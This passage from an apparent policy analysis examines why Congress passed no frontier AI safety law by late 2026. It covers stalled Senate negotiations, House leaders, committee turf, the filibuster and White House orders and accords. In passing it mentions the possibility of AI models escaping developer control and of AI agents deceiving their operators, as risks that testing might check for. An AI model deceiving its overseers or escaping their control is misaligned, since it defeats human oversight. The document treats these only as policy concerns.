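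Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency. But he said the commission would have its own framework by the end of the year, for "when Democrats are in control next year". A party that expects to win the next election has a reason to wait, since it can hope to write a stronger bill later. Lieu was still willing to work with Republicans, and introduced the Kill Switch Act with Moran the following month. By mid-September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of his party's work on AI.

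Obernolte also had trouble with his own leaders. Scalise said in June that he would look to Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Within a week, senior members of both parties had resisted the first major attempt to trade an override for safety duties.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

The best chance of a frontier AI law in 2026 was a Senate bill whose text the negotiators had not published by the election. Thune, by then majority leader, was writing it with Klobuchar, his partner on S. 3312, and with Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair. Few AI proposals had sponsors with that much control over the agenda.

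Cruz considered a markup of AI bills on 29 July, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. He said he wanted to move bills with "a real chance of passing into law" and would first see where the parties agreed. He then called off the markup, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). On 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, 2026).

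The talks drew more attention in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that a race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. LaCasse reported that people familiar with the negotiations had told Semafor his resignation largely motivated the bill. They thought senators could introduce it within a week. The resignation may have added urgency, but Klobuchar had already announced the bill in July. OpenAI was also urging members to pass safety legislation.

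The draft would have created a duty of care, which would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also have blocked the release of some unsafe models, though companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would have overridden state AI laws.

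The three senators had different priorities. Cruz described the bill as a response to catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. According to The Next Web, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The answer affects how strong a duty of care is in practice, because a company that tests its own models also produces most of the evidence that it has been careful.

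Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not in the negotiations, although she had commented on earlier versions of the bill. On 9 September she raised her concerns on X. According to Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), the dispute suggested "a rocky road ahead" for the bill that was still the most likely to pass that year. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and overriding state laws with a federal standard that was too weak. On 15 September she called on the Senate floor for strong federal standards and independent testing.

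The next day a group of advocacy organizations set out similar minimum terms in a letter to the Senate's leaders (ARI 2026). The groups wanted binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no federal limit on stricter state laws. The last demand conflicted with the draft. A Democrat who accepted Cruz's terms would therefore have had to disagree with both Cantwell and many of the groups asking for a law.

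Republican leaders were not confident either. Thune told reporters on 15 September that the bill was the "right approach" but that he would have to see whether it gained "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not expect a vote, citing the short schedule and other priorities. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, Roll Call reported.

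On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he wanted to move forward but "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session. He said he was "frustrated by that". In his account, the delay was due to a lack of Democratic agreement. Klobuchar's public condition was testing with government experts, which suggests she was holding out for a stronger bill.

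The three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to another report, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed anonymous sources from Punchbowl News. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. If the report is right, this is the closest known case of a company holding up a federal frontier bill. But Anthropic wanted to strengthen one part of the bill and weaken another, and the senators could have gone ahead without its approval.

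On the day the standstill became public, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set binding standards, with access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, which blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Warner said he had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress could leave the matter alone. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* (Belmore, 2026) reports that two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the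 tax agency, did pass the Senate.

Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, would set safety standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell was still not involved in Thune's bill. Her framework had no legislative text, and a committee aide said the penalties would have to be worked out in later discussions.

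Thune and Klobuchar's bill was not among the three serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December.

### House leaders and the calendar

The House has no filibuster, so the 60-vote rule could not directly stop an AI safety bill there, but House leaders did not want one. Speaker Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and two days later he said the companies "can self-police". After he and Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September, Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation.

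The congressional schedule also left little time to pass a bill. The House was due to leave in mid-September, and a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The Senate stayed until about the end of the month. As its last week began, the only AI measure that looked possible before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

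House members can bypass their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign it. But the bill must first have been in committee for 30 legislative days, which are mostly days when the House meets. The FRONTIER Act arrived just before the August recess and was unlikely to qualify before the House left in September.

Time was short partly because of earlier choices. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had been available for a year, and Johnson had promised in March to turn the White House framework into law. John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame duck session too. He planned to ask for unanimous consent for his own shutdown bill instead.

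### Whether the 60-vote rule stopped a bill

No frontier AI safety bill failed for lack of 60 votes, because none reached a cloture vote. Those that reached the Senate floor stage were blocked by far fewer than the 41 senators needed to sustain a filibuster, and Warner's bill was blocked by one. At the end of 2024, a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). These included the Future of AI Innovation Act, which had broad support in both parties and from industry. Cruz saw the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

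The threshold still had indirect effects. Because cloture is slow, sponsors try to pass bills by unanimous consent or attach them to larger ones, where a few opponents can block or weaken them. The threshold also affects decisions in committee. Republicans had a majority on the Commerce Committee, so Cruz could have reported a bill without Democratic votes. He said he wanted bipartisan agreement first, which makes sense if a bill needs at least seven Democratic votes on the floor. His statements are the best evidence that the 60-vote rule kept a frontier bill from advancing, although a chair who disliked the Democrats' terms could have said the same.

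Abolishing the filibuster might not have produced a safety law. In 2023 and 2024, Senate Democrats would still have needed the Republican House to pass a bill. In 2025 and 2026, Senate Republicans could have passed a bill without Democratic votes, but judging by Cruz's proposals, it would probably have combined a broad override of state laws with light duties on developers. Johnson would still have had to bring it up in the House.

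Agenda control fits the record better than polarization alone. Bills that divided Republicans stopped where Republican leaders and chairs decided what happened next. If polarization were the main obstacle, bills with sponsors from both parties should have advanced. S. 3312 did get out of committee in 2024, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act did not. Still, the bills that stopped may not have had the votes to pass anyway. No public count of support exists for any of these bills, and Roll Call judged in September 2026 that none had a "critical mass".

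### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Their Senate gains included seats in Ohio and South Carolina. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to put AI safety on their first-day agenda (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*).

The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. The majority party in each chamber chooses that chamber's leaders and committee chairs. A Democratic majority in the House would take control of the schedule from Johnson, Scalise and Guthrie. One in the Senate would put Cantwell in line to return as chair of the Commerce Committee, and she could then schedule a markup of her own framework. If control of the agenda was the main obstacle, frontier AI bills should start to get markups and floor votes in 2027.

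The Democrats will have to settle their own differences first. Trahan, Lieu's commission and Cantwell each had a separate plan, and some House Democrats wanted a new select committee on AI.

The 60-vote rule also remains. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election and would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 alone. With a majority of 51, they would need nine Republicans for cloture, the same number as in 2023 and 2024. Republicans could still ask for preemption of state laws in return. Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding it takes 67 senators if all 100 vote, seven more than cloture requires.

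## Competition between committees

Congress has no committee on AI. Several committees can claim part of the subject, and some observers blame rivalry between them for the lack of a law. This rivalry is separate from party conflict, because the competing chairs usually belong to the same party.

The Future of Life Institute's guide lists eight Senate and seven House committees with a role in AI policy. A committee usually claims jurisdiction over AI through an agency it oversees or an older subject it covers, such as interstate commerce or the courts. The table shows the committees with the strongest claim to each part of a frontier AI bill and their 2026 chairs.

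| Part of a bill | Senate committee | House committee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI | Commerce (Cruz) | Science (Babin) | Cantwell's framework |
| Powers for the Secretary of Commerce | Commerce (Cruz) | Energy and Commerce (Guthrie) | FRONTIER Act |
| Testing by the Energy Department | Energy and Natural Resources (Lee) | Energy and Commerce (Guthrie); Science (Babin) for research | Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill |
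| Orders from the Secretary of Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (Paul) | Homeland Security (Garbarino) | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Liability and court procedure | Judiciary (Grassley) | Judiciary (Jordan) | SAFE AI Act |
| Export licenses | Banking (Scott) | Foreign Affairs (Mast) | ENFORCE Act, on exports of dangerous AI systems |

The House divides jurisdiction over AI safety more than the Senate does. In the Senate, a bill that has NIST write safety standards and the Secretary of Commerce enforce them falls mainly to the Commerce Committee. In the House, it falls to both the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, the two that received the FRONTIER Act.

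### Choosing a committee by choosing an agency

Sponsors can influence which committee gets a bill by choosing which agency to put in charge. Romney's bill of December 2024 would have created an office in the Commerce Department, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Hawley and Blumenthal assigned testing to the Energy Department, which strengthened the Energy and Natural Resources Committee's claim to their bill. Mike Lee of Utah chaired that committee, while Cruz, who preferred light regulation, chaired Commerce. But the Senate refers a bill according to its main subject, so a bill about commercial AI products could go to Commerce whichever agency ran the tests.

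There are also practical reasons to prefer one agency to another. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experts who can judge whether a model would help someone build one. Discussing Cantwell's framework, an aide to the Commerce Committee's Democrats told Roll Call that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell nonetheless gave the job of writing the standards to NIST, which her committee oversees.

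A committee chair may want a bill referred to their committee even if it is unlikely to pass. In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King argued that committees gain new subjects largely through referrals of ambiguous bills, and that these referrals become precedents for later bills. The committee that receives the first major AI bills may therefore control AI legislation for years.

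### How referral to several committees can stop a bill

When the Speaker of the House refers a bill to two committees, both normally have to deal with it before it reaches the floor. Suppose, for illustration, that each chair independently has a 40% chance of holding a markup. A bill then has a 40% chance of getting through if it is sent to one committee, 16% if it is sent to two, and about 6% if it is sent to three.

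In practice the effect is usually smaller, because a bill can get past the second committee without a markup. The committee's chair often sends the lead committee a letter that gives up action on the bill but preserves the committee's claim to the subject. The Speaker can also set a deadline, after which the bill moves on without the second committee. If either happens in three-quarters of the cases where the second chair would not have held a markup, the chance of getting through both committees rises from 16% to 34%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the lead committee.

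More committees can claim jurisdiction over a broad bill. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules, for example, give the Judiciary committees a claim to a bill that otherwise mostly concerns the Commerce Department. Obernolte and Trahan cut their draft down to the FRONTIER Act, which fewer committees could claim, although two still received it.

### Evidence of turf disputes

Obernolte gave the clearest first-hand account. In February 2025, shortly after his House task force on AI had finished its work, he told Axios that he wanted the House to create a select committee on AI, a special panel that usually lasts for a limited time. He said the existing committees were pushing back, "feeling like we want to steal their jurisdiction away". He denied that this was the aim and said he did not mind if the House sent AI bills to two or three committees. He just wanted "a nucleus to get it launched".

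House leaders did not create the committee. Obernolte's account is good evidence that committees defended their jurisdiction. But they were resisting a new rival committee rather than a safety bill, and he did not name the chairs involved.

The bodies that Congress did use threatened the committees less. The task force could make recommendations but not approve bills. In the Senate, Schumer expected each committee to advise on how AI affected its own subjects, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap issued after his forums was only a guide for the committees' own bills.

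This approach avoided a fight over jurisdiction, but it left no committee responsible for AI as a whole. Committees tended to work on the parts of AI they already oversaw, which they could do without taking up frontier safety. For example, the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, held an AI hearing in June 2026 at which members asked for a markup of a bill to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

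House Democrats also took care to include the committees when they set up their AI commission in December 2025. They made Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, co-chairs by virtue of those positions, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025), from Representative Lofgren's office. This gave both committees a say but left neither clearly in charge.

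In late November 2026 the New York Times reported that turf battles between committees and the slow pace of legislating were holding back bipartisan efforts to regulate AI. Faisal, who summarized the report, wrote that turf fights rather than policy were blocking a law. But his article also describes disagreements over mandatory testing and state laws, and it identifies no bill that failed because two committees both wanted it. The two senators he quotes, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, complained that Congress was slow.

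Faisal reports that Guthrie, the chair of Energy and Commerce, said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. This would be direct evidence that a chair stopped the bill, but Faisal gives no reason for the decision. His account of the bill also calls for some caution, because he wrongly lists Obernolte as a sponsor of the revised version.

### Proposals for a select committee

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Gallego asked Thune and Schumer to support a Senate select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the senator's office, describes a committee with leaders from both parties, power to subpoena witnesses and documents, and a duty to recommend legislation. The committee would also study jobs, elections, children's safety and energy use. On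 29 September, Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had also called for a bipartisan select committee.

Hickenlooper took up the idea after the election. In a letter of 19 November to Schumer and Van Hollen, the candidates for majority leader, he asked for outside evaluation of AI models and suggested that the Senate consider banning AI systems that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wrote that a select committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees", which seems meant to reassure committees worried about losing their authority.

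Senate Democrats had not settled on a select committee and were still debating how best to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, wanted a single committee drawn from both chambers. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* focused on the danger of AI systems that carry out AI research themselves.

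A select committee could give members and staff time to learn the subject, and its hearings could put pressure on companies. But setting one up takes time, and existing committees already had detailed bills to work on. The other chairs could also ignore a select committee that can only recommend legislation. One that could approve bills itself would be more useful, but the existing committees would have more reason to oppose it.

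Even a powerful select committee can fail if its members disagree about policy. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee to reduce the federal deficit and guaranteed its bill a vote in both chambers, with no amendments and no filibuster. The committee's six Democrats and six Republicans could not agree on a bill.

### Did bills with one committee get further?

If rivalry between committees were the main obstacle, bills that needed only one committee should have done better than those that needed several. The table compares some of the main AI bills.

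| Bill or package | Committee | Binding duties on developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | Senate Commerce | None | Approved in 2024, then lapsed |
| S. 3312, accountability bill | Senate Commerce | Yes, for listed uses | Approved in 2024, then lapsed |
| S. 5616, Romney's bill | Senate Commerce | Yes | Lapsed without a markup |
| S. 2938, Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | One Senate committee | Yes | No markup in over a year |
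| Ten House Science bills | House Science | Few or none | Approved in 2026; no floor vote by mid-September |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | House Energy and Commerce; House Science | Yes | No markup |

The House Science package gives only weak support to this explanation. In one sitting, the committee approved all ten bills that Babin presented in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, while the FRONTIER Act remained pending. But most of the ten dealt with uncontroversial subjects such as research and education, so they might have passed just as easily through two committees.

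The Senate is a better test because it rarely refers a bill to more than one committee. Disputes over multiple referrals therefore cannot explain why the Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills never had a markup. Both bills, like the FRONTIER Act, would have imposed duties on frontier developers. In this small group, a bill's requirements for frontier developers predict its progress better than the number of committees it was referred to.

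Bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law also cleared committee in both chambers but were never enacted. Senate Commerce approved one in 2024, and the House Science Committee advanced a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Rivalry between committees can also affect Senate bills that are not referred to a second committee. In September 2026, Cruz blocked an AI safety bill from Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. The bill mainly concerned the Commerce Department, which Cruz's committee oversees. Cruz may have objected partly because the bill bypassed him, though he did not give that as a reason. Talks between Cruz and Klobuchar stalled over what their bill should require, and neither senator blamed another committee.

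Competition between committees can speed up legislation, because a chair who fears losing jurisdiction over a subject has a reason to act first. If committees had been competing hard for control of frontier safety, at least one would probably have marked up its own bill to establish a claim, but none did. Most chairs seem to have wanted to protect their authority over AI without using it to regulate frontier developers.

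### What happens when leaders want a bill

Congressional leaders can settle turf disputes quickly when a bill matters to them. In June 2002 President George W. Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security, a plan that affected the work of a dozen House committees. The House created a select committee, gave the other committees until mid-July to send it their recommendations, and passed the bill later that month. The attacks of September 2001 had created unusual pressure to act, but the example shows that the rules allow leaders to resolve such disputes within weeks.

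House leaders also moved quickly on AI when they wanted to stop states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House voted on the budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium only eleven days after the moratorium was released. Energy and Commerce wrote the clause, although it affected state courts and consumer protection as well as commerce. By June 2026, when Scalise said he would look to Energy and Commerce, Republican leaders had largely settled which House committee would lead on frontier AI. The committee received the FRONTIER Act the next month and did not mark it up.

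The Senate majority leader can use Rule XIV to put a bill directly on the calendar without a committee vote. Thune could therefore have bypassed any committee that refused to act on the bill he was writing with Klobuchar and Cruz. He did not, and bypassing a committee would not have settled the dispute over testing before the bill reached the floor.

The strongest evidence that competition between committees mattered comes from 2023 and 2024. Schumer led the Senate, wanted AI legislation and had spent months preparing his colleagues for it, but he left the bills to the committees. Overriding the chairs would have lost him goodwill he needed for other work, and a Senate bill would still have had to pass a Republican House. Committee jurisdiction probably made a broad AI bill slower and harder for him to pursue. By 2026 the leaders had clearer ways to get around committee disputes, but House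 leaders did not want a frontier safety bill and the Senate negotiators had not agreed on one.

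## The White House under Biden and Trump

The congressional leaders who decide which bills get a vote pay close attention to the president, especially one from their own party. Joe Biden, president until 20 January 2025, said he wanted AI legislation. Donald Trump, who succeeded him, mostly wanted AI companies to regulate themselves.

Only members of Congress can introduce bills, but a president can ask for one, have his staff send a draft, and lobby members. This works best on his own party and can put off the other. The political scientist Frances Lee found that in Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, senators split more sharply along party lines on issues the president had taken up, even those that did not usually divide the parties.

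A president can also threaten a veto. Suppose a majority leader thinks a bill has a 40% chance of passing both chambers and that Congress would not override a veto. He would give the bill an 8% chance of becoming law if he thought a veto was 80% likely, and a 32% chance if he thought it was 20% likely. His private view of what the president would do can therefore matter more than the president's public statements.

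A president can also act without Congress. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can put duties on companies only if an existing law gives the president or an agency that power. A voluntary agreement needs no legal authority, because nobody has to comply with it. Both can make a new law seem less urgent. The table shows the main actions on frontier AI.

| Action | Legal duty on developers | Legal authority | What a later president could do |
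|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | None | None needed | Stop asking companies to keep them |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Report on the largest models | Defense Production Act | Revoke it, as Trump did |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | President's control of agencies | Replace it |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None; optional government review | President's general powers | Revoke it |
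| White House accord, September 2026 | None; six companies promised four layers of control | None needed | Ignore it |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None; six companies agreed to deadlines | President's control of agencies | Disband it |

Only Biden's order put a legal duty on frontier developers, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

### Biden's commitments and his order

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, and to guard the files that contain a trained model. They also promised to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September.

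The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but no such federal regulations ever did. A company that broke a promise mostly risked bad publicity, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but one section imposed requirements on companies. Developers training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the model's protection against theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. The FRONTIER Act later used the same 10²⁶ threshold.

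Biden's order mainly required developers to report information, although a note by the law firm Linklaters, *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, describes it as imposing testing and reporting requirements. No model had to pass a test, and the order gave the government no power to stop a release.

The legal basis for the reporting duty was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to secure military supplies, and that Biden was stretching it to oversee software. The act gave the duty some force, because willfully refusing such a request for information is a crime, but Biden would probably have needed a new statute to license or block models.

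The Commerce Department had begun collecting reports by early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. In August 2024 it reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not make test results public or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

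### Repeal and the action plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to collect reports from developers. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and drop whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Another president could restore the reporting duty just as quickly, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

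Trump also told his advisers to write an action plan, which the White House published as *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Most of the plan was about cutting regulation, building data centers and exporting American AI. It acknowledged that frontier models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and recommended that CAISI test for these risks in partnership with developers. It did not ask Congress to make the tests compulsory.

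The plan did not bind any company. It set out what the president wanted agencies to do, and they could do it only with the powers and money they already had.

### The order of June 2026

The White House became more interested in frontier models after Anthropic announced Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. Mythos partly inspired a draft order on AI safety, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Trump rejected the draft on 21 May and canceled the signing ceremony over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported.

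The Next Web described the draft's 90-day government review as mandatory, but EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in universities, described it as voluntary in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Even so, EDUCAUSE reported, industry representatives objected that the review would slow their releases. In both accounts, the final order was weaker than the draft.

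Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It directed the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or to escape its developer's control, would not by itself bring it under the order.

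In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority and named no statute that would let him regulate developers. One clause specifies that the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Another rules out any right that a person could enforce against the government in court. Congress could still have passed a licensing law, but Trump was not asking for one.

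The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find some risks. The order also provided no new funding.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House on 4 August, and the meeting produced the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the details private and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the framework or for legislators to copy it.

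The administration used compulsion as well as consent. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, but does not identify the legal authority. Such a demand can be as effective as a law as long as the company complies. But Congress has not set limits on such demands, and no court will unless the company sues.

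### Trump's September statements and the accord

In September 2026, as warnings from AI researchers and executives grew more urgent, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he posted that the only control AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, Roll Call reported. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

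Trump's answer to the warnings was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document using Trump's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

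1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company acts on them.

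Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements and applied only to companies that chose to sign. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer that skipped its yearly audit could have owed up to $1 million a day. Amazon's Jeff Bezos had lunch at the White House that day, but Amazon was not among the six signatories. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump told reporters, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

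On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Congress has given the task force no legal powers, though some members, such as Ferguson, run agencies that have them.

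The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It asked a council of presidential science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of AI models. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about six weeks after the 119th Congress ends, so a member who wanted to see the results before voting on a bill would have had to wait for the next Congress.

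The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Each of the six companies was to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remained voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before any auditing had begun.

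### Did Republicans hold back because of Trump?

Republican leaders had obvious reasons not to pass a law that their president was attacking, but none of the senior Republicans whom Roll Call quoted in mid-September cited Trump's opposition as a reason for inaction. John Barrasso pointed to the schedule, and Cruz to the need for Democratic agreement.

Thune also blamed differences with Democrats. In an interview published on 23 September, he told Axios that they wanted mandatory testing before release, which his draft left optional. Maria Cantwell wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, and Thune worried that this would make the executive branch too strong (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

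Members have reasons not to admit that they fear a president, so their silence about it proves little. Thune, however, disagreed with Trump openly. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that on the day of Trump's post about guardrails, Thune said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. He had talked to Trump privately a few weeks before the interview and described him as "not really dug in" against guardrails. If Thune meant this, he did not regard a veto as certain. He may also have been trying to make it easier for Trump to change his mind.

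The Senate talks had run into trouble before Trump's September posts, so the timing does not suggest that the posts stopped them. Cruz had called off a markup in July, and Semafor had reported renewed disagreements three days before the guardrails post. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill had been pending for about a year by then.

The posts also did not stop Republicans from supporting new measures. John Kennedy planned to introduce his shutdown bill two days after the guardrails post, Josh Hawley published his call for mandatory testing on the day of the accord, and Celeste Maloy backed the SAFE AI Act in November. But none of the three controlled the schedule, so they could disagree with Trump without forcing a vote.

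Trump's views were also well known long before September. He repealed Biden's order in January 2025 and advised Congress in his March 2026 framework not to create a new AI regulator. A committee chair could have decided at any time since then that a safety bill was not worth a markup, and such a decision would have no recorded date to compare with Trump's statements.

Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to write its own rules first. He was retiring and had already contradicted Trump in public, so he had little to lose by opposing the president. His hesitation to legislate, at least, seems to have been sincere.

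The explanation fits the House better. On 14 September Speaker Mike Johnson said that "we may need to do something", although he stressed existing guardrails and corporate responsibility. The next day he said that the companies could regulate themselves and that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Johnson may simply have agreed with Trump, since he had warned against smothering innovation the day before the guardrails post. Brett Guthrie also reportedly said that month that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance, but there is no public evidence that Trump asked him to stop it.

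### Did executive action take the place of a law?

Johnson's reaction to the accord is the best evidence that it did. Outside the White House on 29 September, he praised it as the industry's own "statement of principles", with "robust internal controls" and both internal and external review. He did not describe any bill he wanted. Roll Call quoted him as saying that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

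The Senate talks had already stalled when the White House released the accord. Everett and Gold had reported the stall hours before, early on 29 September. The accord could have contributed to it only if senators were waiting to see what the accord contained, which is possible because Johnson had announced the meeting two weeks earlier.

Several members wanted to make the administration's work permanent by law. Hawley wanted a law on testing "so we know that it's going to be done going forward". Warner's bill, which Cruz blocked on the day of the accord, would have replaced the optional review with mandatory access before release. It would also have required developers to report security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

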